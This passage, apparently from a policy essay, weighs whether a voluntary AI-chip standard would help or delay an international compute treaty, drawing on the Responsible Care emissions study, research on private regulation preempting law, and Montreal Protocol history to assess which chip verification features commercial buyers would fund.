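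The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the total with that expected for a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their branch. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly.

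The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report reductions that the programme had not caused.

King and Lenox think the programme worked partly as a "smoke screen", making careless companies look careful and letting them cite their membership if an accident led to a lawsuit. They contrast it with a similar body in the American nuclear power industry, which was backed by a government regulator. That body twice passed its assessment of a company to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that more successful programmes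 often use third parties to check compliance.

The result applies most directly to promises about conduct, such as a developer's promise to limit its training runs. A chip standard could do better, because the chip signs evidence that an outsider can check. But at present the owner decides who sees the evidence, and a manufacturer can keep a bad S.A.F.E. review private. King and Lenox could do their study only because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions to a public database. No comparable database shows which data centres run attestation, so researchers would struggle to tell whether a chip standard had changed anything.

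### Whether voluntary action reduces demand for law

A weak programme may do further damage by making governments less likely to regulate. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An earlier draft of the paper reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

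This is awkward for AI chips, because a standard is useful only if nearly every designer adopts it, and there are few enough designers to make that realistic. The most successful standard could therefore also be the one that leaves the most people thinking no law is needed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of regulators, companies and boycotts, likewise finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

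These studies concern domestic regulation. Governments negotiating over AI would probably care more about their rivals' behaviour than about an industry programme. But a standard that discouraged national law would still remove the bottom layer of Ansari's plan. In one small counterexample, Senator Scott endorsed the chip bills even after NVIDIA promised to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign GPU-rental companies.

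A standard can also delay a treaty by locking in a weak design. Ansari notes that if researchers break a cryptographic method built into the hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware. Companies replace AI chips often enough that a poor circuit would not last long. But the software and contracts that hyperscalers build around a specification could last much longer, and hyperscalers would have little reason to change them to help inspectors. Ansari also warns that proposals which ignore determined cheats can create "a false sense of security" and hold back stronger proposals.

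### The Montreal Protocol and which came first

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a case in which industry and a treaty helped each other. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. People disagree about whether companies already had substitutes when governments signed the protocol.

Companies knew which chemicals might replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and with little sign of new regulation, they ended their research programmes around 1981.

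By then, voluntary action had dealt with aerosols, which were the easy part because pump sprays were a cheap replacement. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, and other consumer companies followed. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that the US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was harder because it required new chemicals and redesigned equipment.

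In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs and supported them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. CFCs were also barely profitable, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, as long as governments restricted CFCs.

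A year later, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 1998 and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for key uses were still at least five years away.

Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals that do not affect ozone. Patents on the substitutes were flat before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, then rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave a rise of 135 per cent. The number climbed gradually rather than jumping straight after the signing, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished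 inventions.

The candidate chemicals were therefore known before the treaty, but most of the work to make them usable came afterward. Once companies had invested in substitutes, further cuts became cheaper, and governments agreed to a complete ban in amendments in 1990 and 1992. The modest first agreement could lead to a strict one because it was binding.

One voluntary practice, reporting CFC production, did help. The trade association that later ran Responsible Care had set up a reliable reporting system, and DuPont's scientists saw from its figures that growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had cancelled out the cuts in aerosols. A voluntary register of AI chips could help negotiators in a similar way, even if it set no limits.

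For AI chips, attestation resembles the aerosol problem, because companies can adopt it cheaply and have their own reasons to do so. Metering is more like refrigeration, where companies did little until they expected binding rules. The comparison is weaker on profits, because DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs. NVIDIA might gain from a rule that made owners replace chips without meters, but it would probably lose sales under a cap on training. The comparison is also weaker on security, because no country expected to gain a military advantage by keeping its CFCs.

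Gomes uses the Montreal Protocol to argue that a treaty can start with new chips and let old ones wear out. That approach is reasonable for gradual pollution, where each old refrigerator adds a little to the damage, but it is riskier for AI because a state could gather its old chips in one place and train a dangerous model. A treaty would therefore also have to count old chips.

### What a treaty could reuse from a chip standard

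Suppose the United States and China agree to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese inspector visits a data centre in Texas. For each chip in a random sample, the inspector would:

1. read the chip's identity and look it up in a register;
2. send it a random number and check the signed reply;
3. examine the chip and its enclosure for tampering;
4. compare the chip's log of operations with the runs the owner has reported;
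5. confirm that the chip still follows the rules both governments approved.

The table shows whether commercial buyers would probably pay for each feature behind these steps, based on who loses money if the feature fails.

| Feature | Would buyers pay? | Why | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Yes | Owners want to find their chips and know they are genuine | A certificate that does not rely on the chipmaker alone |
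| Open attestation protocol | Yes | Customers want to check equipment from several suppliers | A duty to answer a foreign inspector |
| Tamper evidence | Partly | Developers want to protect models in other companies' buildings | Seals that a state could not secretly replace |
| Logs a foreign inspector can check | No | Owners want logs for billing and repairs, but not for a rival government | Records the owner cannot alter, which also protect trade secrets |
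| Rules no single party can change | No | Shared control could hold up an urgent security update | Approval of changes by several governments |

Commercial demand would therefore lead to much of what an inspector needs to identify a chip, but little of what the inspector needs to find out how its owner has used it.

A standard could leave room for the rest by reserving space for a second certificate, including protected memory for logs, and letting the chip require several signatures before it accepts new rules. Gomes suggests making the interface for checking a chip public while letting each company keep its own circuit designs private. These provisions would probably be much cheaper to design in than to add later. But if a chip has an unused feature that lets governments approve its rules, a foreign buyer might see it as the beginnings of a kill switch. The specification would have to state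 openly who could turn the feature on.

How much a delay matters depends on what the standard includes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reliable meter takes six years to develop and spread. Without a standard, states sign a treaty in five years and only then start work on the meter, so it is ready in year eleven. With a standard, they feel less urgency and sign in year eight. If the standard includes the meter and work on it starts now, it is ready before they sign. If work on the meter still waits for the treaty, it is ready in year fourteen.

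| | Treaty signed | Meters in wide use | Treaty can rely on meters from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | Year 5 | Year 11 | Year 11 |
| Standard that starts work on a meter now | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Standard limited to identity and attestation | Year 8 | Year 14 | Year 14 |

A standard that starts work on the meter delays the signing of a treaty but brings a verifiable treaty forward by three years. If the standard covers only identity and attestation, a verifiable treaty comes three years later. Buyers would probably fund only the limited standard, so governments that wanted the meter would have to pay for its development before they had agreed to use it.
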